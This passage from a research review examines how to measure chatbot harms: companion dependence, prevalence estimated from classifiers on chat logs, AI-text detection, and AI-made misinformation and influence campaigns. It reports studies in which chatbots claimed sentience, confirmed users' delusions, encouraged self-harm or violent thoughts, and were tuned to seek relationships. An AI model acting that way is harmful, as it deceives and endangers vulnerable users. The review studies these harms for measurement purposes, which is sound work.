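| Annoyance | The person wants a useful or enjoyable service back | Boredom, complaints, questions about when it will return | The complaints stop when service returns, or a rival service will do |
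| Attachment | The person feels a bond with one particular companion | Missing it, or grieving after it changes | Refusing a substitute that works equally well |
| Dependence | The person cannot cut down or copes badly without it, and their life suffers | Failed attempts to stop, lost sleep, neglected work | Interviews or records that follow the same person over time |

Researchers have distinguished annoyance from attachment fairly well. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) examined what happened when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, after which some users felt that their companion had become someone else. The same researchers asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost their companion, a favourite app, a brand, a game character, a car or a pet. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), users expected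 to be about as disappointed over losing the companion as over losing the other things, but to mourn it more than any of them except a pet. Counting negative posts would not separate disappointment from mourning.

Measured attachment also varies widely depending on who is posting. In the first 48 hours after OpenAI removed GPT-4o, 78.4% of the Japanese posts in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) described the loss in terms of attachment, compared with 38.2% of the English ones. Some English-speaking users were just as emphatic, including one quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) who compared the switch to meeting a new person.

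Observing people's behaviour can help, but it is ambiguous too. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which participants talked to chatbots adjusted to be more or less relationship-seeking. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye. On average, those with relationship-seeking chatbots were not significantly more likely to do so, because many people with the coldest version also said goodbye.

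*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of posts about lost or altered companions. It examined 19 events, including shutdowns, new restrictions and model changes, using 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit forums. It compared the 90 days before each event with the two weeks after it. To allow for wider changes in mood, it also followed forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as rough negative controls.

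After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1% and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 5.8%. The increase in stress then faded. If 5% of posts had expressed anxiety before, about 5.5% would afterwards, which is a modest change and far smaller than a 30-fold surge. Suicidal expression also appeared to rise, by 11.5%, but the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no change.

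The type of event mattered more. Where the company had removed or restricted something that sustained the relationship, the odds of suicidal expression rose 46% more than where it had not. Attachment explains that gap better than ordinary annoyance does, since users complain about clumsy updates too. However, the comparison covers only 19 events, and Do and colleagues generally included an event only if users had visibly objected to it or had lost access altogether, which favours events with strong reactions. The people who post after an event may also differ from those who posted before it, so a forum can sound more anxious without any individual becoming so. Do and colleagues therefore describe their results as changes in public expression, not in anyone's clinical health.

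Posts by people who say they want to stop come closest to describing dependence. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) compared teenagers' posts about Character.AI with the standard components of behavioural addiction. Many teenagers described using it more over time and feeling distressed when they tried to quit, and one had skipped meals to keep chatting. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a user recalls having a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. University of British Columbia researchers made a similar comparison using 334 posts by people who called themselves addicted or feared they were, according to the university's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* One pattern they found was a constant search for information, which suggests that people can become dependent without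 being attached to a companion.

These accounts are good evidence that the problem exists and of what it is like. They cannot show how common it is, because the researchers selected people who already thought they had it. They also cannot show whether it is becoming more common, because the share of cases that people post about probably rises as "AI addiction" becomes a familiar idea.

### Adding a survey

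Unlike a collection of online posts, a survey can represent a known population. AISI asked 2,028 people, chosen to match the UK census, how often they used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. Of these, 33% had done so in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. With a sample of this size, the margin of error on the 4% is a little under one percentage point either way.

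These figures measure use, not dependence, but they show how little of this activity is posted about on forums. In a country with tens of millions of adults, 4% is well over a million people, while r/ChatGPT averaged about two therapy posts a day worldwide.

If daily emotional use rose from 4% to 5%, two surveys of 2,028 people each would probably not detect it, because the difference would be only about 1.5 times its standard error. A forum provides new data every day and might show the change within months, but the posts would not show whether use had grown or people were just posting about it more.

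A repeated survey could ask people whether they had tried to cut down on chatbot use and failed, whether they had lost sleep or neglected work because of it, and whether they had ever posted about it. The last question would directly estimate the capture rate (the share of dependent people who post about it), and repeating it each year would show whether that rate was changing. The sample would have to be much larger than 2,028 people. If 1% of adults were dependent and 5% of those had posted about it, a survey of that size would find about 20 dependent people, only about one of whom had posted.

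## What do chat logs add, and how should rare harms be counted?

Chatbots log every conversation, including ones people would never tell anyone about. The capture rate is therefore much less of a problem than with forum posts, which exist only if somebody decides to write them. But AI companies hold nearly all the logs, and there are far too many for people to read, so programs have to sort them. The most serious harms are so rare that even a program with a low error rate can wrongly flag more conversations than there are real cases.

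### What the companies have published

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to assign each message in a representative sample of ChatGPT messages to one of 24 topics. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the sample came from 1.5 million conversations, all on consumer accounts, and that the researchers read none of the messages. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is about 48 million messages a day.

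In October 2025 OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three narrower problems.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. The rows overlap, because one person can show several signs. For suicide, the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, but the share of users does not. OpenAI's third category is the closest to dependence. It covers exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

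Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has studied a broader harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call people "disempowered" if they come to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't their own, or act against their own values. The researchers analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as technical tasks, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

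In 0.076% of conversations, Claude's replies had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. These ratings describe risk, and signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% the user had acted on Claude's advice or sent a message it had drafted, seemingly against their own values and often with regret. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a lower bound, because many people never return to tell the chatbot what happened. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so complaints would be a poor way to find these conversations.

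Single conversations and messages are often hard to interpret out of context. In a later post, OpenAI acknowledged that signs of risk may be spread over many messages or buried in ordinary ones. Microsoft's researchers tried to deal with this in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) by having a model read all of a user's conversations, write a short profile, and then use the profile to classify each conversation. The data are proprietary, as in the other company studies.

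### What donated chats add

ChatGPT users can download their complete history and give it to researchers. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (the same main title as the OpenAI paper), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to do so. They received 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, along with each donor's age and gender. A program on the donor's computer removed names and contact details before the researchers received the data.

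Complete chat histories can show whether individuals have changed. For 449 long-term users, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months with the last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings, made statements or reflected rose by 13.7 percentage points, and it rose for 81% of these users. New kinds of users joining ChatGPT could have caused the increase in emotional posts on Reddit, but not this rise. However, the comparison leaves out people who soon gave up on ChatGPT.

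One of the researchers also read 400 of the expressive conversations. Very few were purely emotional. Users typically described a worry about health, money or a relationship and then asked a practical question about it. A system that gives each message a single topic may file a message about a health worry under health advice, so the 1.9% probably leaves out a good deal of emotional use, though most of that use is not dependence either.

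In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the most serious cases. They obtained logs, some through a support group and some through journalists, from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and one log ended with the user's suicide. The researchers used a language model to check each message for 28 features, such as a delusional statement by the user or a claim by the chatbot to be sentient.

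The chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages. After a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, 33% and 17%.

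Moore and colleagues included only people who reported harm and whose logs showed delusions. Their results therefore show how a spiral can develop, but not how many users experience one. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show which features distinguish these conversations from others. For example, chatbots may flatter contented users just as much.

| Study | Whose chats | What the researchers could see | Who can check the results |
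|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | A representative sample of consumer ChatGPT use | Labels from a program, but no messages | OpenAI |
| Sharma and colleagues | One week of Claude users | Ratings and summaries of single conversations | Anthropic, though outsiders can reuse its prompts |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 1,252 paid volunteers, mostly young and two-thirds male | Full histories, age and gender | The researchers, and outsiders as far as the released data allow |
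| Moore and colleagues | 19 people who reported harm | Every message the donors supplied | The researchers, though outsiders can reuse their software |

The companies' samples are far better than donated chats for estimating how common something is, though donated chats are better for understanding it. An independent auditor with access to a random sample of company logs could do both, but none of these studies had such an auditor.

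### Messages, users and time

The same behaviour can look common or rare depending on whether researchers count messages or users. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 messages a week, and 1.9% of the 100,000 messages are about relationships or feelings. Those 1,900 messages could come from 950 people (95% of users) who send two each, or from 19 people (1.9%) who write about nothing else.

Emotional use of chatbots probably combines occasional use by many people with heavy use by a few. In the survey behind *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 26.7% of respondents had used ChatGPT for mental health support, which suggests that many people do so occasionally. According to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's summary, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which draws on OpenAI's own logs, found that emotional use is concentrated in a small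 group.

The share of time also differs from the share of messages. If an emotional message takes three minutes to write and discuss, and any other message takes one, then the 1.9% of messages that are emotional take up 5.5% of the time people spend with the chatbot. When someone is losing sleep over a chatbot, the hours they spend on it matter more than the number of messages.

The share of users affected also depends on the length of the period measured. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show heightened attachment in a given week. If the same people show it every week, the figure for a whole year is still 0.15%, which would suggest lasting dependence in a few people. If different people show it each week, the yearly figure is nearly 8% (52 × 0.15%), which would suggest brief episodes in many. OpenAI could distinguish these cases by following users from week to week, but it has published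 only the weekly share.

The right unit to count depends on the purpose. The share of messages or conversations works for measuring how often a chatbot responds badly. Dependence affects a person over time, so the best measure would be the share of users who show signs of it over many weeks.

### Counting a rare harm

Suppose 0.15% of users really are dependent. A classifier catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users, it would give these results:

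| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not dependent | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true share. Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users, about 12%, are dependent. The classifier is fairly accurate, but so few users are dependent that the 1% of other users it wrongly flags far outnumber the real cases. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

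If researchers know the two accuracy rates, they can work backwards from the flags. The share of users flagged is

flagged = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true share = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001335 / 0.89 = 0.0015, or 0.15%, which is the true rate.

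OpenAI did not publish its classifiers' sensitivity and specificity alongside its estimates, or say whether it had made such a correction. If 0.15% is the uncorrected share of users who were flagged, specificity must be at least about 99.85%, because otherwise false flags alone would exceed 0.15% of users. Even with 99.9% specificity and 90% sensitivity, the true share would be only 0.06%.

When Sharma and colleagues validated their classifier, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" counts as a success under this test. The result therefore doesn't show what share of the "severe" ratings were right.

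### How a small drift can look like an epidemic

The correction works only as long as the accuracy rates hold. Suppose specificity slips from 99% to 98.9% and nobody notices. The number of dependent users is unchanged, but the classifier now wrongly flags about 1,000 more people per million, and the flagged share rises from 1.13% to 1.23%. Researchers who still assume 99% would calculate

(0.01233 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89 = 0.0026

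The estimate has risen from 0.15% to 0.26%, an apparent increase of about 75%. With 800 million users, that would add roughly 900,000 nonexistent cases to the count.

A slip like this can happen without any fault in the program. Suppose the classifier checks each message separately, wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and marks a user as dependent after a single flag. Someone who sends 100 harmless messages a week then has about a 1% chance of being wrongly marked that week. If people start sending 110, the chance rises to about 1.1%, which is the slip in the example. New slang, a fashion for role-play or an update to the classifier could have a similar effect. OpenAI warns that its future estimates may not be comparable with past ones, because its tools and definitions keep changing.

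Measuring specificity precisely enough is expensive. To know it to within 0.1 percentage points either way, reviewers would have to check about 38,000 users without the problem, and the estimated prevalence could still be anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.26%. It is much cheaper to check the people the classifier has flagged. If reviewers examined 1,000 of them and confirmed 119, the share of correct flags would be 11.9%, give or take 2 points. Then

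true share = flagged × share of flags that are correct / sensitivity

which gives 0.15%, with a range of about 0.12% to 0.18%. Repeating this check every month would reveal a fall in specificity, because the share of correct flags would drop.

Moore and colleagues checked flags by hand for the two most sensitive categories. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of 133 flagged for violent thoughts. So 38% of the violence flags were wrong, even though the logs came from people in serious trouble. The share of wrong flags would probably be higher among ordinary users, who presumably express such thoughts less often.

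Missed cases are harder to find. In the table above, the classifier clears 150 dependent users along with 988,515 others, so reviewers would have to examine about 6,600 cleared users to find one missed case. An easier way to estimate sensitivity is to run the classifier, with consent, on the chats of people whom clinicians have already diagnosed. However, these people may write more openly about their problems than undiagnosed users do, which would make the estimate too high.

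Running the same version of the classifier on old and new conversations keeps classifier updates from affecting the trend. Sharma and colleagues did this with more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025. But the users who give ratings may have changed. As Claude made fewer simple mistakes, for instance, fewer users would have complained about them, so troubled conversations would have made up a larger share of those rated. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

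### Do chatbots harm people, or do troubled people use them more?

Even if the counts were perfect, confounders would still be a problem. Suppose 1,000 people in a town of 10,000 are lonely, and 40% of them use chatbots heavily, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then 400 of the town's 1,300 heavy users (31%) would be lonely, compared with 7% of people who weren't heavy users, even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness.

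Linking logs to surveys helps only in part. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, OpenAI surveyed people through a pop-up in the app and matched the answers of heavy voice users to their conversations. This can show whether people who write affectionately to ChatGPT also feel lonely, but not which came first. Following people for longer helps establish the order. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being, through less contact with other people. But a divorce or depression could still cause both the chatbot use and the later drop in well-being.

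Trials deal with this by assigning people at random. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or free choice).

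Fang and colleagues' most widely relevant result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable at the end of the study, even after adjustment for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum, so this finding has the same weakness as a correlation in the logs. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly, but the study had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

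The randomised comparisons found small differences. At equal usage times, people in the two voice groups were slightly less dependent than those who typed. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose freely. Adjusting for time weakens the comparison between formats, because the format affected how long people chatted. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day by text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Comparing people who chatted for six minutes a day therefore means comparing unusually keen text users with average users of the expressive voice, and the two groups may have differed from the start.

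Two later trials randomised the chatbot's personality. In the larger one, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2,028 British adults talked to a warmer or colder chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The warm versions were initially 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Yet people who used the warm versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and more interested in having an AI companion in future.

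The researchers looked for people who grew sadder about parting from the chatbot while enjoying it less, which they regard as a sign that dependence may be forming. About 23% of participants fitted this pattern. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person fitted it. This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot's design can cause something resembling dependence, although the pattern is not a clinical diagnosis. Some of the sadness may have been ordinary regret that the study was ending, since it rose mainly in the final week.

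The warm versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression or general well-being. People assigned to talk about emotional subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did include such a group. For three weeks, participants either chatted with Replika or did an activity without AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises what appears to be the same trial, which had 183 participants and used word games as the alternative. The trial found no overall effect of the chatbot on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial would probably have missed any effect smaller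 than 0.4 standard deviations, which is several times the effect on emotional health in the British trial.

All these trials are also far too small to detect rare harms. If chatbots seriously harmed 0.15% of users, a trial with 981 participants would include one or two harmed users. Even if no participants were harmed, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3% (about 3/981).

Only the companies could run a trial large enough. OpenAI has added reminders to take a break during long sessions, for example, and it could give such a feature to a random half of its users and run the same classifier on both halves. As long as the classifier was equally accurate in both, most of the false flags would cancel out:

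difference in flagged share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × difference in true share

If the reminders cut dependence from 0.15% to 0.12%, the flagged share would fall by only 0.027 percentage points. Detecting that drop reliably would take about 2.5 million users in each group, less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Reviewers would still have to check flags by hand in both groups, because people who take more breaks send fewer messages and so have fewer chances to be falsely flagged.

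## Can platform data measure misinformation made with AI?

A false story written with a chatbot can harm people who have never used one, so its author's chat log reveals little about its effects. Researchers have to estimate how many false AI-made items exist, how many people see them, how many of those people change their beliefs, and how much harm follows. In simplified form:

harm = false items × people who see each one × share of them persuaded × share of those harmed

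Suppose 1,000 false items reach 200 people each, 1% of those people believe what they see, and 1% of the believers are harmed. Then 20 people are harmed in total. If production doubles, but each new item reaches only two people, the number harmed rises to 20.2. One extra item that reached a million people would add 100 to that number.

| Quantity | Data that can reach it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
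| False items produced | AI detectors, word frequencies, fact-checks, user notes, incident databases | Detectors find AI use and not falsehood, and the other counts depend on how hard people look |
| People who see them | View counts, browsing panels, repeated test searches | Platforms hold most of the counts |
| Beliefs changed | Randomised trials, repeated surveys | People may behave differently in a trial |
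| Resulting harm | Health, election and fraud records | The records rarely show what a person had read |

Likes and shares don't fit neatly into any row, because people also share false stories to mock them.

### Detecting AI-written text

Most text detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. Some also measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since AI text tends to be more predictable. Early detectors were inaccurate. One that OpenAI released in January 2023 caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI withdrew it within six months.

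With error rates like these, a detector's total can be close to the true number even when most of its flags are wrong. If 1,000 of 10,000 posts are AI-written, the detector flags 260 of them and 810 human posts, or 1,070 in all. That is close to the true number, but about three-quarters of the flags are wrong. If the number of AI-written posts then doubles to 2,000, the detector flags 520 of them and 720 human posts, so its total rises by only 16%.

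Detectors also make more errors on some groups' writing than on others'. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by people taking an English test as AI-written. Newer commercial detectors are much more accurate. The best one tested in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) made almost no errors on medium and long passages. Anyone monitoring this misinformation would still need to recheck their detector with each new generation of models and correct their totals for the remaining errors, as with chat logs.

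Even a perfect AI detector would not show whether an article is true. It would flag accurate articles that a chatbot had polished and miss false ones written without AI.

### Estimating AI use across a whole collection

Researchers can estimate how common AI writing is in a large collection without judging individual texts. Language models overuse certain words, so those words become more common once many authors use AI. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) applied this idea to 1.19 million biomedical papers, using 379 "marker" words that had become markedly more common in 2024, such as "delves", "potential" and even "these".

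For each word, they fitted a straight line to its use from 2018 to 2022 and extended the line to estimate how often people would have used it without AI. If β is the share of papers written with some AI help, then

q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_AI

Here, q is the share of papers that contain the word, p_human is the share that would contain it without AI, and p_AI is the share of AI-assisted papers that contain it. Nobody can observe p_AI directly, but it can't exceed 1. Setting it to 1 gives the lowest possible value of β:

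β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human)

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with an expected 33%. If the expected figure is right, at least 25% of abstracts involved AI, since (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.25.

A single word gives only a loose minimum for the share of abstracts written with AI help, because many of those abstracts don't contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers with at least one word from a set. A set of 200 rare marker words gave a minimum of only 11%. Larger sets with more common words gave higher minimums, because nearly every AI-assisted paper contained at least one of them. Their estimate was the highest minimum that was still statistically stable. In simulations with a known share of AI-assisted texts, the method came within two percentage points of that share.

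Researchers estimated that AI was used in writing 89% of full papers and 68% of abstracts from December 2025. A paper counts even if its authors used AI only to polish a single paragraph, so estimates tend to be higher for longer texts. The estimate was 54% for whole Methods sections but 32% for random 255-word extracts from them. Social media posts are shorter still, and the method would probably miss much of the AI use in them.

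Estimates of AI use depend heavily on the method. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two earlier studies that put AI use at 18% and 35% in the same computer science abstracts from early 2024. Both compared the abstracts with AI text generated for the study, so their results depended on the model and the prompt. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimated that AI had influenced 26.9% of engineering abstracts in 2025, about half the 53% that Holzwarth and colleagues found for biomedical abstracts. Engineers may use AI less, but the engineering study also relied on differences in word frequency (q − p_human), which understate AI use.

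*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) tracked ordinary words as a negative control and found effectively no change in how often they appeared. This makes a general shift in academic vocabulary a less likely explanation for the rise in words used as markers of LLM text.

### Why marker words go out of date

"Delve" was nearly absent from scientific papers before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, according to *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026). Scientists were still using AI, but *Beyond Via* (2026) found that newer models no longer used "delve" and "intricate". Some authors probably also deleted such words because readers had learned to recognise them as signs of AI.

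Suppose the share of abstracts involving AI stays at half, and people use a marker word in 5% of the abstracts they write alone. If 2024 models put the word in 45% of the abstracts they help write, it appears in 25% of all abstracts, and the formula gives a minimum AI share of 21%. If later models use the word in only 15%, it appears in 10% of all abstracts, and the minimum falls to 5%. AI use would seem to have dropped by three-quarters when it had not changed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a computing conference, warns that detectors tuned to the vocabulary of 2023 and 2024 will undercount AI text from 2026 for this reason. It suggests tracking broader features, such as the range of vocabulary, which did not fall back when the models changed.

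The estimate can also be too high because people who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it, and the old trend line would then no longer show how they would write without AI. If people writing alone would now use "these" in 40% of abstracts instead of the expected 33%, the minimum falls from 25% to 17%. Holzwarth and colleagues think such changes are smaller and slower than the direct effect of AI editing. Their results also fit a publisher's survey from mid-2025, in which over 70% of researchers said they used AI to help them write. But the straight trend line becomes less reliable with each year since 2022.

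It can be impossible to tell which of these changes is responsible. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (2026) found that the use of marker words rose steeply from spring 2023 in grants from three funding agencies, then declined at two of them. The paper could not determine whether the decline came from newer models, a different mix of subjects, changes in the agencies' editing or more self-conscious authors. It also notes that the latest data may be incomplete.

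### Fact-checks, user notes and incident reports

Fact-checkers, unlike detectors, judge whether a claim is false. But they choose which claims to examine, and they can check only a limited number. In December 2024 Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checking partners identified during that year's major elections. A month later it announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. Any later fall in American fact-checks of Facebook posts would partly reflect that decision.

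The share of fact-checks that concern AI is less sensitive to budgets than the total, but it still depends on what checkers find interesting. If a team that publishes 100 checks a month decides to look harder for AI-made images, the number about AI could rise from two to ten even if the number of such images online stayed the same.

On X, volunteers write corrections called Community Notes. X shows a note publicly only if people who have often disagreed in the past rate it as helpful, and most proposed notes are never shown. The number of visible notes about AI images therefore depends on how many volunteers are active and how readily they agree, as well as on the number of images. In July 2025, X began a trial in which AI programs write notes. This could increase the number of notes even if the number of false posts stays the same, so a researcher should at least separate notes written by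 programs from those written by people.

An AI incident database can contain many entries for one famous fake and none for an obscure one, as with the self-harm records in the OECD's monitor.

A better method would be to check a random sample of what people saw. Each month, a platform could draw 10,000 views and pay reviewers to check every one for AI-made falsehoods. If such items made up 0.1% of views, the reviewers would find about ten, give or take six, so the sample would need to be several times larger to show a trend. But this method would measure exposure directly, and the result would not depend on which posts someone had noticed.

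### Half the uploads but a few percent of the listening

The music service Deezer has published unusually complete figures on both the production of AI-made songs and listeners' exposure to them. These songs are not misinformation, but the figures show how much production and exposure can differ. According to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which is more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams.

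Many of the streams are also fake. Fraudsters upload tracks and use programs to play them to collect royalties. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If AI tracks make up 2% of streams and 85% of those are fake, people listening to AI music account for about 0.3% of all streams.

Deezer can measure how much AI music is uploaded and played on its platform because it checks every upload and counts every stream. Its detector looks for inaudible traces that music generators leave in the sound. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At those rates, a day with 90,000 AI tracks and 90,000 human ones would produce about 180 misses and fewer than nine false flags. These are Deezer's own error rates, and a new music generator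 might leave traces that the detector doesn't recognise.

The share of listening is low partly because Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations, which the company gives as the reason so few people hear them. A service that recommended them might report a much higher share. Exposure also doesn't grow at the same rate as production. In November 2025, Deezer was receiving more than 50,000 AI tracks a day, and they made up about 0.5% of streams, according to Music in Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. Since then, daily uploads have risen by up to 80%, while the share of streams has at least doubled and may have grown sixfold.

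### How many people see false news?

The best data on exposure to false news predate ChatGPT. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched Twitter accounts to American voter records and found that 1% of the people in their sample accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news sources. Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, combined data on television, computer and phone use, and estimated that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet. Both studies classified whole publishers as fake or not, so they would miss a false AI image posted by an ordinary account. But their results suggest that estimates for AI-made news should report how concentrated the exposure is, as well as the average.

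Researchers can measure exposure to AI-written answers by running searches themselves. Aral, Li and Zuo (*The Rise of AI Search*, 2026) sent Google the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and again in 2025. The share that returned an AI-written answer rose from 42% to 67% in the United States. For queries about Covid, the worldwide share rose from 1% to 66%. Because the queries were identical, changes in what people search for cannot explain the increase.

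Aral and colleagues also found that AI answers linked to more low-credibility sources than ordinary results did. But an answer can cite a poor source and still be right, and they did not measure how many people read the answers. They link the Covid increase to a January 2025 executive order on online censorship and describe the change as almost overnight, but two snapshots a year apart can't show when it happened.

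### Influence campaigns with very different reach

Organised campaigns show the same gap between production and exposure. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign that had used ChatGPT. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also produced batches of social media comments. These would make up most of a count of the campaign's items, but they drew few likes, views or replies.

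OpenAI considers one operation in the Russian campaign the widest-reaching it has found so far. The operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. A Polish news report on one event led a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on the nationalist's supporters, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Some of the campaign's other fakes spread far enough to prompt official denials.

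Not all of this reach can be attributed to AI. NPR reports that the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and that AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work. The Russians also claimed credit for events they had not caused, so their reports are poor evidence of success.

Other campaigns reached few people. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no sign that a Chinese campaign against American data centres had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. A fake research institute linked to Russia also got little reach for its posts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. In 2024 Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, argued that AI helps such operators produce content but not distribute it, as LAist reported. The Iranian articles slightly weaken his argument, since better English may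 have helped the fake journalists get past editors.

OpenAI can see only the campaigns it identifies among users of its products, so these cases can't show how often campaigns succeed. A campaign can also reach people without persuading them. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) considers it an open question whether such campaigns change public opinion.

### Do chatbots leave people misinformed?

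Platform data rarely measure beliefs, so the evidence on them comes mainly from experiments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to about 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election.

AISI also ran randomised trials in which people researched political issues with either a chatbot or ordinary internet search. Both methods increased belief in accurate information and reduced belief in misinformation, to almost exactly the same extent. AISI treats AI's wider effect on belief in misinformation as an open question, because other studies have found that AI can increase it.

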